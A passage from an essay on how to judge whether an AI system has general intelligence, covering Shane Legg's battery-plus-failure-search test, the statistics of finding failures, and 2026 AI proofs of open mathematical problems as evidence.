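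Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026) accepts that current AI can do many of the clever things people do and isn't confined to one kind of problem. But it objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for a specific milestone with large economic consequences. A system could have general intelligence without reaching that milestone.

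### A battery followed by a search for failures

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind whose definition of intelligence stresses a wide range of environments, has proposed a two-stage test. The system first takes a large battery of mental tasks that people can typically do, and it has to reach typical human level on all of them. People then look for another such task at which it falls below that level. If they can't find one after a serious attempt, Legg would call the system an AGI for practical purposes.

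The search makes up for the battery's main weakness, because developers can't prepare a system for specific tasks invented after it is complete. A dispatcher would pass the battery but fail the search within minutes. The searchers also learn from the system's answers and can focus on areas where it seems weak. If skilled people search and find no task that the system fails, its correct answers are thus better evidence of general intelligence than the same number of correct answers to random questions.

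A successful search is harder to interpret. Suppose a system fails at only one in every 10,000 tasks that people can do, and the searchers try 50,000 at random. Their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and deliberate searching would make it higher still. If one failure is enough to disqualify a system, even an extraordinarily capable one will probably not pass. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view implies that this will keep happening, since a mind that works differently from ours will have different blind spots. People would fail a mirror image of the test, in which machines look for tasks that a typical machine can do and a typical person can't.

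Legg's test is stricter than his purpose requires, but it is easy to adjust. The searchers could report how often they found failures, how much effort each took to find and whether the failures had a common cause. They could also let the system practise, since a generally intelligent person often fails at an unfamiliar task the first time. Ten unrelated failures found over months of work would be compatible with general intelligence, but finding within a day that the system couldn't learn the rules of any new card game would be evidence against it.

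Legg's search resembles the CAPTCHA problem because the searchers look specifically for things machines can't do. But the search comes after a broad battery of tests, and it can end. Once people can no longer find ordinary tasks that a system fails, they have nothing left to make a new CAPTCHA from.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Another way to rule out stored answers is to set problems that nobody has solved. AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's method without human input.

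No lookup table could have contained these results. Imitating the literature would have misled a model about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because many published results assumed the hypothesis was true. Computers can also check the proofs, which removes the doubt about correctness that may arise when a person grades an essay.

An unpublished answer can still leak in part. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. As *Live Science* reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. The proof is correct either way, but if the main idea came from people, the result is weaker evidence that the system can find such ideas itself.

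Solving an open problem doesn't require general intelligence either. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. Like Deep Blue, which could only play chess, EQP could only do one thing, which was to derive equations from other equations.

The systems of 2026 are much broader than EQP, with results in several areas of mathematics and computer science, but all of these results come from one kind of work, in which the problem is stated exactly and a computer can verify a solution. Developers can train systems cheaply for such work, as they can for programming. We also seldom hear about the problems that AI tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate a success rate. Researchers could get one by listing open problems from many fields in advance and publishing the result of every attempt. The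 list would have to include problems in history, medicine or engineering, where a proposed answer may take years to check.
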